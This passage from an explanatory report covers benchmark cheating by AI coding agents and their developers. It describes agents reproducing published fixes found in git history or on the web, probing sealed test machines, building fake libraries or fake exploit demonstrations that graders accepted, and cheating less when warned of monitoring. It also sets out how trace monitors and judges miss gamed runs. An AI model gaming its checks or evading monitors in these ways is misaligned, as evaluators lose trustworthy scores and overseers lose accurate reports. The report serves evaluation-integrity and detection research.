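Monk Z works on Ante, an agent that had twice led the same leaderboard, and so had an interest in discrediting OB-1. But Terminal-Bench confirmed that OB-1 contained stored solutions. Monk Z thinks several of OpenBlock's methods would have been fine if the company had disclosed them. For example, developers often record successful runs to learn what an agent does well, and many give their agents written guides to particular kinds of work.

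Monk Z could examine the package because a web archive had kept a copy. Without the software, an auditor has to rely on the trajectories.

### Answers in ForgeCode's instruction files

At the end of March the leading entry was ForgeCode, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, with a pass rate of 81.8%. The company gave a plausible explanation for its success in *Benchmarks Don't Matter — Until They Do (Part 1)*, which describes how it raised the agent's pass rate from about 25% to 78.4%, the latter with one of Google's Gemini models. Its engineers stopped the agent from asking questions that nobody was there to answer, renamed its tools and made it keep a list of unfinished work.

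Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania then audited the 364 passing trajectories from the leading submission. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, reports that ForgeCode's scaffold loaded AGENTS.md instruction files, which were not part of the benchmark, before the agent started work. Of the 364 trajectories, 110 mentioned AGENTS.md or "project guidelines". Many of the files seem to have given only ordinary advice, such as how to install software, but on at least two tasks the file contained the answer.

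One of these tasks was to identify the AI model that led a public ranking in August 2025. In all four passing runs, the agent first did its own research, which did not support the answer it eventually gave. It then opened the instruction file, which contained the expected answer and a note that an earlier run had scored zero with a different one. The agent submitted the answer from the file and checked it against the same file.

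To estimate how much the files had helped, Stein and colleagues took every run that mentioned them and substituted the result of the next-best submission using the same model. ForgeCode's pass rate fell to 71.7%, and its rank from 1st to 14th. This is a severe correction, because many of the 110 runs may have received nothing improper. The researchers confirmed cheating in nine. A pass rate of 81.8% with 364 passes implies about 445 runs, so scoring only those nine as zero gives

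(364 − 9) / 445 = 79.8%

That is still slightly above the next two agents in the audit, which both passed about 79%. ForgeCode's legitimate score probably lies between the two estimates. Stein and colleagues couldn't narrow the range because they had only the file passages that appeared in the trajectories.

They also examined about 900 passing runs from six other high-scoring agents and found only one attempt at gaming, which failed. All the confirmed cheating therefore came from one developer, though its entries held three of the top four places.

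### How Meerkat searches many runs

Stein and colleagues found the answers with Meerkat, a program that searches a whole collection of trajectories for a kind of misconduct that its user describes in ordinary language. It works in four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, so that similar trajectories have similar lists.
2. A clustering program uses these lists to sort the trajectories into groups, and into smaller groups within them.
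3. An agent receives the description, the trajectories and the groups. It compares the groups, spends little time on those that look harmless and reads suspicious runs more closely.
4. The agent scores each run by how likely it is to be part of a violation, and gives a verdict on the whole collection.

A typical monitor reads one run at a time, so it might treat an unfamiliar instruction file as part of the task. An auditor who compares runs can see that the same kind of file appears in unrelated tasks.

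For reward hacking, however, one run often contains all the evidence. Stein and colleagues compared Meerkat with a monitor that reads one run at a time, using runs from ImpossibleBench and TRACE, another collection of labelled coding runs. They assembled sets of 10 to 100 runs. At most 5% of the runs in each set involved gaming, except in the smallest sets, which contained a single such run. Each method ranked the runs from most to least suspicious.

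The researchers measured the rankings by average precision. This takes the precision at the position of each gamed run and averages the results. If a set has two gamed runs and the method ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, so the average precision is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1. For sets of 100 runs, the results were:

| Collection | Model doing the reading | Meerkat | One run at a time |
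|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | Qwen3.5 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| TRACE | Qwen3.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| TRACE | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| TRACE | GLM-5 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Meerkat did somewhat better on ImpossibleBench but no better on TRACE, so an organiser looking for ordinary reward hacking would lose little by reading runs one at a time. The groups clearly helped the agent, since an agent using Qwen3.5 scored only 0.42 on ImpossibleBench without them. In an experiment on a different task, detecting misuse of AI models, a deliberate attack sharply reduced Meerkat's accuracy.

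The researchers also ran Meerkat on 464 successful runs from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. They confirmed cheating in 16 of them (3.4%), across 13 tasks and four models. They describe this as about four times the rate in earlier audits, including the one by CAISI. The comparison is rough because the audits covered different runs and CAISI's figure of 0.3% was a share of its logs, not only of successful runs.

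On BountyBench, another security benchmark, Meerkat found an agent that couldn't carry out a real attack because some software was missing. The agent built a fake demonstration, which the grader accepted.

### How many flags would be wrong

People had to confirm Meerkat's findings because even an accurate judge makes many mistakes when gaming is rare. Suppose an invented judge reads the 464 Cybench passes, catches 95% of the gamed runs and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It produces

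16 × 0.95 ≈ 15 correct flags

448 × 0.02 ≈ 9 false flags

Nine of the 24 runs the judge flagged are honest. A person could check all 24, but automatically setting flagged scores to zero would penalise those nine.

False flags can also change a ranking. An agent that never cheated but had ForgeCode's 364 passes would get about seven false flags, which would lower its score by 1.6 percentage points if nobody overturned them. The top two entries on the leaderboard for the successor benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, are 0.3 points apart.

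Real judges may be less accurate than the invented one. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, 2026) collects 3,632 runs in which agents exploited flaws in their tasks. A model judge distinguished these runs from others with an AUC of 0.97, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen gamed run above a randomly chosen other run 97% of the time. Its AUC fell to 0.92 when it couldn't see the agent's reasoning.

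This drop in AUC, from 0.97 with the agent's reasoning to 0.92 without it, could cause the judge to miss many more gamed runs. If the judge's scores for gamed and honest runs follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold is set to flag 2% of honest runs, the judge would catch about 73% of gamed runs with the reasoning and 47% without it. For the 16 gamed Cybench runs, that is about 12 and 8. An organiser who requires trajectories should therefore ask for the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, where the model's maker makes it available.

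### Terminal-Bench's rules and four cases

After these discoveries, Terminal-Bench announced separate procedures for gaming by models and by developers:

| | Reward hacking | Developer cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The model passes through a loophole, without showing the ability that the task measures | The submitter alters the benchmark to help its agent, or gives the agent information about specific tasks |
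| Detection | An agent judge reads every passing run | Automatic checks of the settings, and reports from the community |
| Penalty | Zero for the run | Immediate removal of the submission |
| Afterwards | The submitter can challenge the finding | The team decides whether the organisation may return |

The judge relies on trajectories, which submitters must provide for every passing run, so much of the evidence comes from the people under suspicion. Reports from outsiders such as Monk Z are still important because the judge can't examine anything a submitter leaves out.

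Terminal-Bench has published four cases, with the submitters' explanations where it had them:

| Agent and company | What Terminal-Bench found | Submitter's response | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OB-1, OpenBlock (2025) | Changed time limits | Said it didn't know this was cheating | Score withheld until resubmission |
| OB-1, OpenBlock (2026) | Solutions stored in the agent | Public apology | Removal |
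| Pilot, QuantFlow | Each task's tests uploaded with the agent | Said this was an accident, caused by reusing its own testing code | Removal, with an invitation to resubmit |
| ForgeCode | Solutions placed in instruction files | None reported | Zero for the affected runs |

The organisers were lenient at the start, as in OpenBlock's first case. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the company gave its agent 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks had a limit of five minutes. This lengthened the limit for 75 tasks and shortened it for three. Terminal-Bench said it believed OpenBlock had acted in good faith. It replaced the score with a footnote, clarified its instructions and added a checklist for approving submissions. After OpenBlock resubmitted, its agent OB-1 took first place again.

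Six months later the company submitted the version with stored solutions. The mild response in 2025 didn't prevent this, but we can't tell from one repeat offender whether a harsher response would have. The first offence may also have been an honest mistake, in which case we could learn little from it about how the company reacts to penalties.

ForgeCode received a milder penalty than Pilot, although answers had reached the agent in both cases. Terminal-Bench says ForgeCode's agent downloaded solutions from the internet and put them in its own instruction file. By that account, the case resembles reward hacking, for which the penalty is a zero. Stein and colleagues call it developer cheating and say the developer supplied the file. Their evidence includes the passage about an earlier run's score of zero, which is hard to explain if the agent had only downloaded a published solution. Terminal-Bench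 also listed the case under cheating, but did not explain in its announcement why it chose the lighter penalty.

### When a zero is not enough

As the earlier formula for the expected profit from gaming showed, taking back the gain may not be enough to deter it. How well a zero works also depends on how likely an honest attempt is to succeed. Take a hard task on which an honest attempt succeeds 5% of the time and a cheat would succeed 90% of the time. The judge catches 90% of cheats and scores them zero. The chance of getting a pass by cheating is then

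0.90 × (1 − 0.90) = 9%

Cheating is still the better strategy on this task, because it succeeds 9% of the time and an honest attempt succeeds only 5% of the time. An entrant who is caught scores zero, the same as for an honest failure. If that is the only penalty, the judge would have to catch more than 94.4% of cheats to make honesty the better choice.

On an easier task, where an honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time, the same judge deters cheating because the entrant would give up a likely pass. Scoring detected cheating as zero therefore deters it least on the hardest tasks. Those tasks often decide the order at the top of a leaderboard, and a developer can limit its cheating to them.

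A penalty beyond the zero changes the calculation. Let d be the share of cheats that the judge catches and L the extra marks that an entrant loses each time, where a pass is worth one mark. On the hard task, cheating stops paying when

0.90 × (1 − d) − d × L < 0.05

| Cheats caught | Expected marks from cheating, with a zero as the only penalty | Extra loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | More than 0.04 |
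| 50% | 0.45 | More than 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.72 | More than 3.35 |

If the judge detects cheating reliably, a tiny extra penalty is enough to deter it. If the judge catches only half of the cheats, deducting one additional mark for each one caught would still work. If it catches few, the penalty must be much larger, such as removal from the leaderboard, which also takes away all the marks the developer earned honestly.

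The risk of removal rises as a developer cheats more often. If the judge has an independent 20% chance of catching each gamed run, a submission with nine gamed runs has a 13% chance of escaping detection (0.8⁹).

False flags add up in the same way. With a false-positive rate of 2% per pass, an honest submission with 364 passes has about a 0.06% chance of avoiding every flag (0.98³⁶⁴). A rule that removed submissions after a single unchecked flag would remove nearly every honest submission of that size. Organisers can safely impose the harsher penalty only after a person has confirmed the evidence and the submitter has had a chance to reply.

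The same problem can arise in training. If a developer scores detected cheating as zero with no further penalty, a model may still earn rewards on the hardest tasks more often by cheating than by working honestly.

### An audit of every trial

An organiser who runs all the tests doesn't have to rely on submitters' records. The company Mercor ran all the tests for OWE-Bench, a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks such as designing an aircraft or making a database faster. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,912 trials, in which 14 models each attempted every task eight times. The models all worked in Mercor's own harness, so the company's November 2026 audit of these trials dealt with reward hacking, not cheating by outside submitters.

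Language models read every trial, and people then checked each finding against the agent's commands, the task's instructions and the grader before counting it. Cole and colleagues counted an attempt only if the commands showed the agent pursuing the score without doing the intended work. They accepted an agent's stated reasoning as support but never required it, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. This treats the models more equally, but it may miss cases where only the reasoning would have revealed the purpose of an innocent-looking command. The researchers list 11 borderline cases separately.

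The researchers found attempts in 38 trials (1.3%), including attempts that failed or that the agent later reversed. In ten of these trials, the agent copied worked examples that came with a design task, which the researchers consider the least clear-cut kind of attempt. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, with attempts in 11 of its 208 trials (5.3%), but seven of the 11 were on the same task. The researchers caution that a model with no recorded attempts may still have made some.

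Because the rate was so low, checking by hand was essential. The hypothetical judge from the Cybench example would have raised 93 flags on these trials, and about 57 of them would have been wrong.

Only eight of the 38 trials had earned any reward, and Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 points, and the rankings did not change. Several agents had tried to tamper with the grader, but none raised a score that way, because the grader ran separately with a clean copy of the checking code.

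## Sealed test environments and repaired tasks, 2025 and 2026

Mercor's separate grader stopped agents from tampering with their scores, but it couldn't have stopped an agent from submitting someone else's correct answer. SWE-bench and the benchmarks modelled on it are especially exposed to this, because most of their tasks have a published solution.

### Tasks made from fixed bugs

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced the method. It draws its tasks from bug reports that developers had already resolved in open-source Python projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. For each task, the agent receives the bug report and a copy of the project from before the fix, and writes its own repair. It doesn't see the developer's fix or the tests that came with it. The research institute Epoch AI considers this realistic because the agent starts with what a maintainer of the project would have seen.

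Programmers usually keep a project's past versions in a system called Git. Restoring an older version changes the visible files but doesn't erase the later versions. Poolside explains that unless someone removes the later versions, the history runs up to the day the benchmark's makers copied the project, so it often includes the fix.

In September 2025 users of SWE-bench reported that agents were searching this leftover history. The benchmark's maintainers said they had thought their code hid it. They also said that only recent models had begun to look there, in a small fraction of runs, but they had done only a quick search and had no automatic way to check older runs. IQuest-Coder-V1, however, searched the history for the fix in 24.4% of its runs, though closing the leak lowered its score only from 81.4% to 76.2%. The maintainers removed the later versions from their test images, the ready-made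 copies of the machine on which an agent works, but images that people had already downloaded still had the leak. They made further corrections in early 2026.

### OpenAI withdraws from two benchmarks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500. On 23 February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests, which mostly lower scores, and contamination, which raises them.

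To look for faulty tests, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. Some tests passed only repairs written in a particular way. In one task, the tests called a new function by a name that the bug report never mentioned, so a correct repair that used a different name failed. Other tests checked for more than the task described. One task mentioned only one bug, but its tests covered three because the developer's fix had dealt with all three at once.

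The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no agent could pass them honestly, the highest possible score without cheating would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

Contamination showed up when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting that its description didn't explicitly mention. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting. Faulty tests like these increase the advantage of contamination, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass when understanding the bug isn't enough.

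OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced details of some fixes, and Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. This shows that the models had seen some of the solutions, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points they gained from them. The Decoder noted that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for the withdrawal, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially open models. But OpenAI's evidence included its own models, and anyone can check its examples of faulty tests because the tasks are public.

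OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks. It had found only rare and milder signs of contamination there. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, this time only because of faulty tasks. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A researcher working with investigator agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

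OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if the top model passed every sound task, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones. Weak tests that accept incomplete fixes can explain some of these passes. The model could have passed other broken tasks by remembering or copying the original fix.

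### A 20-point jump over a weekend

In May 2026 Poolside reported that copying had inflated its Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-Bench Pro during a training run. The score rose by about 20 points over a weekend, to around 64%, which would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Staff became suspicious because its scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped in the same way.

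The agent had been reading the fixes in the projects' leftover history. Someone had reported this leak in SWE-Bench Pro the year before, but Poolside's images still had it. The company found the same problem in Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, in SWE-bench Multilingual. It sent repairs to the maintainers of the affected benchmarks.

After Poolside cleaned its images, the agent looked for the fixes on GitHub. Poolside tried blocking the site, but the software that set up and graded the tasks needed it. Programmers also have good reasons to visit GitHub, such as reading a library's code. The block worked fairly well on the SWE-bench family, but agents then tried web archives, other code-sharing sites and registries that distribute software packages. Not all of these searches succeeded.

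Cutting off the internet altogether would make some benchmarks impossible to run. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to download a video. On another Terminal-Bench task, about computer graphics, an agent found a small published program that solved a similar problem and drew on it without copying it directly. Poolside wouldn't dismiss this as cheating, because recognising that a problem resembles a solved one is an important part of programming.

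Poolside also added a sentence to the instructions forbidding the model from copying solutions from the web or the project's history. In early tests this reduced the copying but didn't end it. The company still thinks the sentence is worth including, because a developer can fairly penalise a model for breaking a stated rule.

### Cursor's audit of 731 runs

Cursor sells a code editor and its own coding model, Composer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how the company had an agent read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, run at the model's highest effort setting, "max". The auditing agent didn't know which runs had passed, so the outcome couldn't influence its verdict.

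It concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. In 57% of all runs, the model found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the leftover history, since Cursor was still using old images. Some agents began searching after noticing a clue that the bug was old. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce the bug with a copy of the program already on the machine. This copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear, and the agent inferred that someone had already fixed it.

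Cursor then repeated the tests in a sealed harness that removed the project's history until grading and blocked network access except to approved package registries.

| Model | Fall on SWE-Bench Pro | Fall on SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 14.1 points (87.1% to 73.0%) | 9.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 20.7 points (74.7% to 54.0%) | 7.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 1 point | Under 1 point |

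The sealed harness also changed how the models ranked. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists for SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from 15th to 8th, while Composer dropped from 9th to last. Some of the smaller shifts may be due to chance, because the benchmark has only 300 tasks.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. Composer competes with Anthropic's models, and the post promotes CursorBench, the company's own benchmark, which uses private code. But Composer's score fell further on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes it less likely that Cursor designed the test to make a rival look bad. Jain doesn't say how often the auditing agent was wrong, which is a more serious weakness. The amount of copying also depends on the prompt, since models tried to copy more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

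Sealing the harness also removes legitimate help, so the drops in score may overstate how much models gained from copying. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, which suggests that honest work on these tasks rarely needs the web, though newer models may rely on it more.

Copied fixes made up 63% of the model's successes, but sealing the harness lowered its score by only 14 points. A score of 87.1% on 731 tasks means about 637 successes, of which about 401 were copied. Sealing the harness removed only about 103 successes, so the model could apparently have solved roughly three quarters of the copied tasks by itself. The 14-point drop matters more for choosing between models, while the 63% matters more for judging whether an agent will do the work it was asked to do.

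### Cutting the network or stating a rule

Blocking the network prevents an agent from reaching a published fix, but the agent may still look for one. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) compared network blocking with a written rule in *Shortcutting the Fix*. They ran three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual three times per task, using images that did not contain the project's later history. The rule required agents to work only from the supplied project and not to use published or remembered fixes.

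The table gives the lowest and highest results among the three models. An attempt counts as successful if the agent found hidden information that helped it.

| Conditions | Runs with an attempt | Runs with a successful attempt | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, no rule | 61–90% | 44–79% | 81–90% |
| No internet, no rule | 59–91% | 24–34% | 71–77% |
| Internet and rule | 10–14% | 4–9% | 73–77% |
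| No internet, with rule | 9–14% | 4–9% | 73–79% |

Without internet access, the agents succeeded much less often but tried about as much as before. Some could still write a fix from memory, which no harness can block. The rule greatly reduced the attempts and lowered pass rates to about the same level as cutting the network did. Its effect was far larger than the effect of instructions in METR's work or on Zhong and colleagues' SWE-bench tasks, possibly because this rule names the forbidden sources.

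We can't tell from these results how much honest web use helps, because the rule discouraged that too. The verdicts are also not fully independent, because Ludwig and colleagues had the runs judged by a panel of the same three models they were testing. People agreed with the panel on 87.8% of its verdicts about attempts, but they checked only one model's runs.

The researchers also tested the models on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 original tasks. With internet access and no rule against shortcuts, agents still attempted them in 56% to 89% of runs, but succeeded in only 6% to 17%. Writing new tasks makes copying much harder.

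### Rebuilding SWE-Bench Pro

Organisations that wanted to keep using SWE-Bench Pro had to repair it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, patched a copy for its public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the repositories' later commit history and blocking access to GitHub. It warns that the official images in Harbor, a widely used harness, may still have the leaks. Two companies could therefore publish scores on the same benchmark when only one had blocked copying.

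In September 2026 a separate team released SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which corrects 102 tasks that users and earlier audits had reported. It also blocks code-sharing sites and hides leftover test files. Dan, Da and colleagues note in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) that with these leaks closed, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes.

In October, Dan, Da and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI released their own, more thoroughly repaired version. They fixed 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Much of the search for faulty tasks was automatic. One model compared each task's instructions with its tests, and another judged whether failed runs were the agent's fault or the task's. These final audits flagged 200 tasks, which 23 engineers then spent 404 hours checking, or about two hours per task.

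The engineers' main rule was that the instructions must ask for anything a hidden test checks, without saying how to program it. They corrected instructions rather than tests, and discarded any task whose tests were at fault. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then wrote a code fix using only the corrected instructions. The correction stood only if this fix passed the hidden tests.

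| Main problem | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The grader or test machine was faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Tests required something that the instructions didn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Tests missed part of the task | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions gave away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradicted the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The team repaired or discarded 480 tasks, or 66% of the benchmark. That is more than twice the share OpenAI estimated was broken, but the two figures measure different things. The team changed only the grading files in 223 of the 480 tasks, often to run fewer unnecessary tests, and most of the repairs under "Other" fixed no defect.

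The new version also has a stricter harness. While an agent works, it can connect only to the model that runs it. The harness then applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project and grades them there. The old harness graded each repair on the machine the agent had just used, which is one of the flaws BenchJack checks for. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could get full marks under the old harness without changing the project's code, by replacing a program that the grader relied on.

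Grading in a fresh copy also caught some real cases. When agents couldn't download a library they needed, a few built a fake one. Their repairs passed on the agents' own machines but failed in the fresh copy, where the fake library didn't exist. This method can't catch a forgery that an agent includes in its repair, so the team checks repairs for forgeries separately.

Before the team blocked network access, one leading model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them, so, as in Cursor's audit, it could do most of the copied tasks without copying. The other 114 would add 15.6 percentage points to its score on the original 731 tasks, which is more than enough to change the order of a leaderboard.

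How much copying a seal prevents depends on what it still lets through:

| Sealed version | What the agent can reach | Remaining way to get a fix |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS | The internet, except GitHub | Other websites |
| Cursor | Approved package registries | Newer releases of the same software |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Only the model | The model's memory |

Although the strict harness prevents copying, scores on the new version are very high, partly because the tests no longer reject so many correct repairs. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solves 99.1%, a difference of two tasks. The benchmark is still useful for comparing weaker models, and on a set of 51 hard tasks the systems score from 52.9% to 98.0%. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the projects and their fixes were public before the developers released these models, so nobody knows how much of the 99.4%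 comes from memory.

### Searching when there is nothing to find

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (November 2026) tested what agents do when a sealed machine holds no copy of the fix. The 20 tasks came from three large projects: the Linux operating system, the video software FFmpeg and the programming tools of LLVM. Agents could read the code and propose a repair, but not change any files. They had no internet access, and Gui had removed the projects' later history.

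Nearly every model still looked for the answer. Agents usually began with honest work and started searching when they got stuck. At least one model searched on 18 of the 20 tasks. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned that it was probably taking a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere on the machine. It searched several places, found nothing and went back to the task.

Gui sorts the searches into three levels of severity:

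| Level | Where the agent looks |
|---|---|
| Low | Later versions in the project's ordinary history, or the project's public site |
| High | Git's internal storage, for versions that no longer appear in the history |
| Critical | The rest of the machine, including the limits of the sealed environment |

These results don't show how common the behaviour is, because Gui picked tasks hard enough to provoke it and the tables record a type of search if it happened in any of three runs. The study also leaves out the GPT and Qwen models for technical reasons, and doesn't rank the models it includes.

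Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested separately as a baseline, showed almost no sign of searching. Gui concludes that Anthropic's recent models no longer have the problem users had reported in earlier ones. Cursor's audit contradicts this, since it found the same model copying most of its successful answers, though under very different conditions. Cursor's standard harness let the model edit files and reach the open web, where the fixes were actually available. A model that behaves well in one harness may therefore behave differently in another.

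People can also reasonably disagree about which of these searches are cheating. Gui treats looking through a project's whole history as honest because programmers do it routinely. Gui can count listing the software installed on a machine as critical, although programmers often need to know what is there. The exception is one task where the agent had to find out why a program wouldn't build. When a model writes a fix from memory, Gui considers it honest work, while Ludwig and colleagues consider it a shortcut.

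Gui argues that models learned to search for answers in training environments where developers had left the answers behind. Poolside's weekend jump fits this explanation, but Gui didn't train any models to test it. If Gui is right, sealing a benchmark corrects the score but leaves the model just as likely to search. Gui's sealed machine contained nothing worth finding, but on a programmer's own computer the same searches could reach other projects and stored passwords.

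## Rules, monitors and score penalties in evaluators' tests, summer 2026

According to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), most platforms for testing agents haven't adopted seals like these because they would have to change their infrastructure. An evaluator who can't seal the machine can still tell the model not to cheat, watch what it does, and score any cheating as a failure. Three evaluators published results on these measures in June and July 2026.

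### Telling 22 models not to cheat

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models from seven developers the same 23 medium-difficulty hacking puzzles from Cybench. The agents had a command line and tools for searching and reading the web. They could spend up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps on each puzzle.

Each model tried every puzzle once under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The first set didn't mention cheating. The second told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately, without searching the internet for the solution or reading the answer from the test machine's files. The third added a warning that the evaluators were monitoring the run, a list of prohibited actions, and a threat of automatic failure even for a correct answer. The researchers left out 23 runs in which one model, Grok 4.20, mostly gave up without doing anything.

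Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked every run for cheating. It tended to miss signs buried in long runs, so the researchers added a program that searched for suspicious patterns, such as a web query naming the competition that a puzzle came from. Sonnet 4.6 then reconsidered the cases where it and the program disagreed, and a person decided any that remained unresolved. The researchers didn't measure its accuracy on these runs beforehand. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the 22 models under test and had one of the lowest cheating rates, though the program and the human reviewer limited its chances of favouring itself.

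| | No rule | Standard rule | Strictest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 (37.1%) | 30 (14.7%) | 11 (5.9%) |
| Runs with cheating through the web | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Runs with probing of the test machine | 15 | 29 | 20 |

The rules cut cheating by about three quarters, and honest passes rose from 132 to 174. Models that would have looked up a solution had to keep working, and some then solved the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 11 of its 19 passes with no rule and in none of its 20 passes under the standard rule.

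Kouremetis and colleagues seem to overstate how much cheating inflated some scores. They say it inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold, because only two of its ten passes were honest. But the same model solved nine puzzles honestly under the standard rule, so it had most of the ability its ten passes suggested and hadn't used it.

The strictest instructions combined a list of prohibited actions, a threat and a warning about monitoring, so we can't tell which had the most effect. This matters outside the test because a model that behaves well only when it expects to be watched may cheat in ordinary use.

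### Models that kept cheating

Eight models still had at least one cheated pass under the strictest rule. Grok 4.20's behaviour hardly changed, as it tried to cheat on 12 puzzles without a rule and on 10 with the strictest one. In one run, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a published solution after about 145 messages of honest work and noted that it shouldn't read the solution. About 80 messages later, still stuck, it read and used it.

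In a July summary of the paper, also called *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) counts four models for which a rule increased cheating. The evidence for this is thin, because the count is based on cheated passes, and in three of the four cases attempts to cheat didn't rise. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from one cheated pass to two under the standard rule, but its attempts fell from 12 to 8. Qwen3 Coder Next attempted to cheat on four puzzles under every set of instructions, but succeeded more often under the strictest. Grok 4.20's apparent rise is measured from the run that the researchers excluded.

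That leaves Gemini 3 Flash, whose attempts rose from 7 puzzles to 16 under the standard rule and then fell to none under the strictest. This could be a real effect, but each model tried each puzzle only once, and the largest change among 22 models is usually partly luck.

The paper also reports that cheating moved from web searches to probing the test machine for the answer. Web cheating certainly fell, but probing rose only from 15 runs to 20, out of about 500, which could easily be chance. The stronger evidence for a shift is that seven models probed the machine under the strictest rule but never without a rule.

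Without a rule, 40 of the 78 cheated passes came from five puzzles that no model solved honestly. Under the strictest rule, models solved two of the five honestly, nine times in all, and never solved the other three. In runs with cheating, the first attempt to cheat typically came 57% of the way through under this rule, compared with 42% without a rule. Both results fit the earlier arithmetic on penalties, in which cheating is hardest to deter where honest work is unlikely to succeed.

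### Three cheating rates for the same benchmark

Kouremetis and colleagues describe cheating on Cybench as an order of magnitude more common than earlier audits had suggested. The rates measure different things, however:

| Audit | Rate | Share of | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | At least 0.3% | All logs | Passing with an answer or walkthrough found online |
| Stein and colleagues | 3.4% | Successful runs | Confirmed cheating |
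| Kouremetis and colleagues | 37.1% | Successful runs | A pass with any attempt to cheat, even a fruitless web search |

Dreadnode's figure of 37.1% falls to 15.4% when its 78 cheated passes are counted as a share of all runs. Definitions of cheating also differ. If an agent searched for a published solution, found nothing and then solved the puzzle by itself, Dreadnode would count the run as a cheated pass, but CAISI would not.

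Dreadnode also used newer models, gave every agent a web search tool and chose puzzles that were difficult but solvable, which probably left more agents stuck. Its first set of instructions did not forbid searching. Kouremetis and colleagues point out that other evaluations may have discouraged cheating by default.

These differences are large enough that nobody can say how much of the gap reflects a real increase. Whether the baseline runs involved cheating at all also depends on whose definition one uses, as with o3's look-ups. Of the 167 runs, 161 involved the web search tool that the evaluators had supplied, and no instruction forbade using it to find the solution.

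### Five models under AISI's monitor

AISI's own cybersecurity tests do have rules, and each task defines which systems the agent may attack in its search for a hidden string. In July 2026 AISI published an analysis of five models, with 475 runs for each, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). All five attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

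| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

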